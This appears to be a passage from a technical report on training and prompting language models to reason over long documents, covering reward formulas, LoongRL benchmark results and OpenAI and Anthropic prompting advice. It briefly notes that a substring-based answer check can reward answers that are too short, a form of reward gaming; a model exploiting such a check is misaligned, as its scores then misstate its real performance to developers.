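*R*<sub>add</sub> is the average of the answer score and the evidence score. *R*<sub>mult</sub> is approximately the square root of their product, so it is high only when both scores are high. A correctly formatted response with the right answer but none of the evidence earns about 0.44, and one with half marks on each earns 0.6.

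After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on looking up a value after a mathematics problem rose from 23.0% to 97.6% on short inputs and from 7.5% to 86.3% on long ones. The training data included the same kind of task, so a large gain is unsurprising. The model's gains on RULER, which tests retrieval more widely, are better evidence. These gains increased with input length, from 6.8 points at 4,000 tokens to 16.1 at 128,000, although no training example was longer than 10,000 tokens.

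Restricting the output in this way requires control over how the model generates text, so a user can't get the same guarantee from a prompt. The user can still ask the model to quote each fact when it uses that fact in its reasoning.

### Planning and rechecking without instructions

Training can also teach a model to follow the steps these prompts prescribe. In LoongRL, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, and it still learned to plan and recheck.

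The table compares this with other ways of training Qwen2.5 models to reason. The R1-Distill models learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. QwenLong-L1 is the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model after further reinforcement learning on texts of up to 60,000 tokens. "Question answering" is the average over the five long-document test sets.

| Model | Question answering | RULER at 128,000 tokens |
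|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 53.1 | 73.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.9 | 28.2 |
| LoongRL-14B | 74.2 | 79.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.5 | 40.9 |
| QwenLong-L1-32B | 70.1 | 70.2 |

Learning to reason made the 14B R1-Distill model better at answering questions but much worse at finding things in very long texts. That loss isn't inevitable, since LoongRL improved both scores and training on longer texts raised the 32B model's RULER score by 29 points. A reasoning model that does badly on long documents may therefore need different training more than a better prompt.

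On question answering, LoongRL-14B nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 (74.9) and OpenAI's o3-mini (74.5), both from early 2025. Three of the five test sets come from the same collections as its training questions, so the comparison favors LoongRL-14B. On the other two, NarrativeQA and Qasper, it scored 14.9 and 18.5 points higher than the untrained model, so the improvement carries over to other kinds of question.

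The model's score depended on how answers were checked during training. Wang and colleagues had the model put its final answer in a marked box, then counted it as correct if either it or the reference answer contained the other. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 72.4 when trained with this rule, 69.2 when the match had to be exact and 65.2 when another language model judged the answers. Because the rule applies only to the boxed answer, it avoids the main fault of plain substring matching. It can still reward an answer that is too short, since any fragment of the reference would pass.

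### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

Developers began to discourage step-by-step prompts when they released reasoning models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told users of its o-series to avoid the phrase "think step by step", because the models already reasoned that way, and to give brief, high-level guidance instead. OpenAI now lists its guide to those models, *Reasoning best practices*, under "Legacy APIs".

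More recent advice covers long documents as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) has a sample prompt for inputs of more than about 10,000 tokens. *Using GPT-6.2*, for the company's newer models, has no such prompt. Anthropic gives the same advice on long documents for all its current models.

| Models | Control over reasoning | Advice for long documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Effort setting, with reasoning off by default | Outline the relevant sections, restate the user's constraints, tie claims to named sections, and quote or paraphrase fine details |
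| GPT-6.2 | Effort setting, starting at medium | No special prompt |
| Current Claude models | Effort setting on most models; some always reason | Put the documents first and the question last, and ask for relevant quotes before the task |

The GPT-5.2 prompt resembles fact-and-reflection and makes most sense for a model that isn't already reasoning. Its instruction is to write an "internal" outline, but with reasoning off the model can only write one in its response. OpenAI says the prompt reduces errors and that the guide draws on internal testing and customer feedback, but it publishes no figures. The GPT-6.2 page has no such prompt, which may mean that the newer models don't need one, or only that the page is mostly about other behaviour.

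Anthropic says that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than steps written by hand, and suggests asking for step-by-step reasoning only when the model's built-in reasoning is turned off. Claude Fable 5.2 and five other recent models may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning in the response. They could therefore decline any of the three prompts in this report, since all three ask for step-by-step reasoning. Asking only for quotes avoids this problem and keeps the first half of fact-and-reflection.

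The published evidence for this advice is thin and old. Anthropic's 2023 tests of quoting used Claude 2 and Claude Instant 1.2. In guidance from the time of Claude 3, Anthropic said that putting the question at the end of the prompt could improve responses by up to 30% in its tests. It still says that placing documents first helps all models, but it no longer gives a number.

On GPT-6.2, OpenAI's interface now places text from the "instructions" field after the rest of the input, so a scaffold entered there will follow the document. Instructions that stay the same from call to call belong in the first message, where OpenAI can cache them.

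These models also make scaffolds harder to test. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from reasoning at medium effort and above, so researchers can't use the direct-answer baseline of earlier experiments at those levels. GPT-6.2 doesn't accept the temperature setting that researchers use to limit randomness. To test whether asking for a plan or a list of quotes helps, researchers should compare that prompt with the default one at the same effort level and sample several responses to each question.
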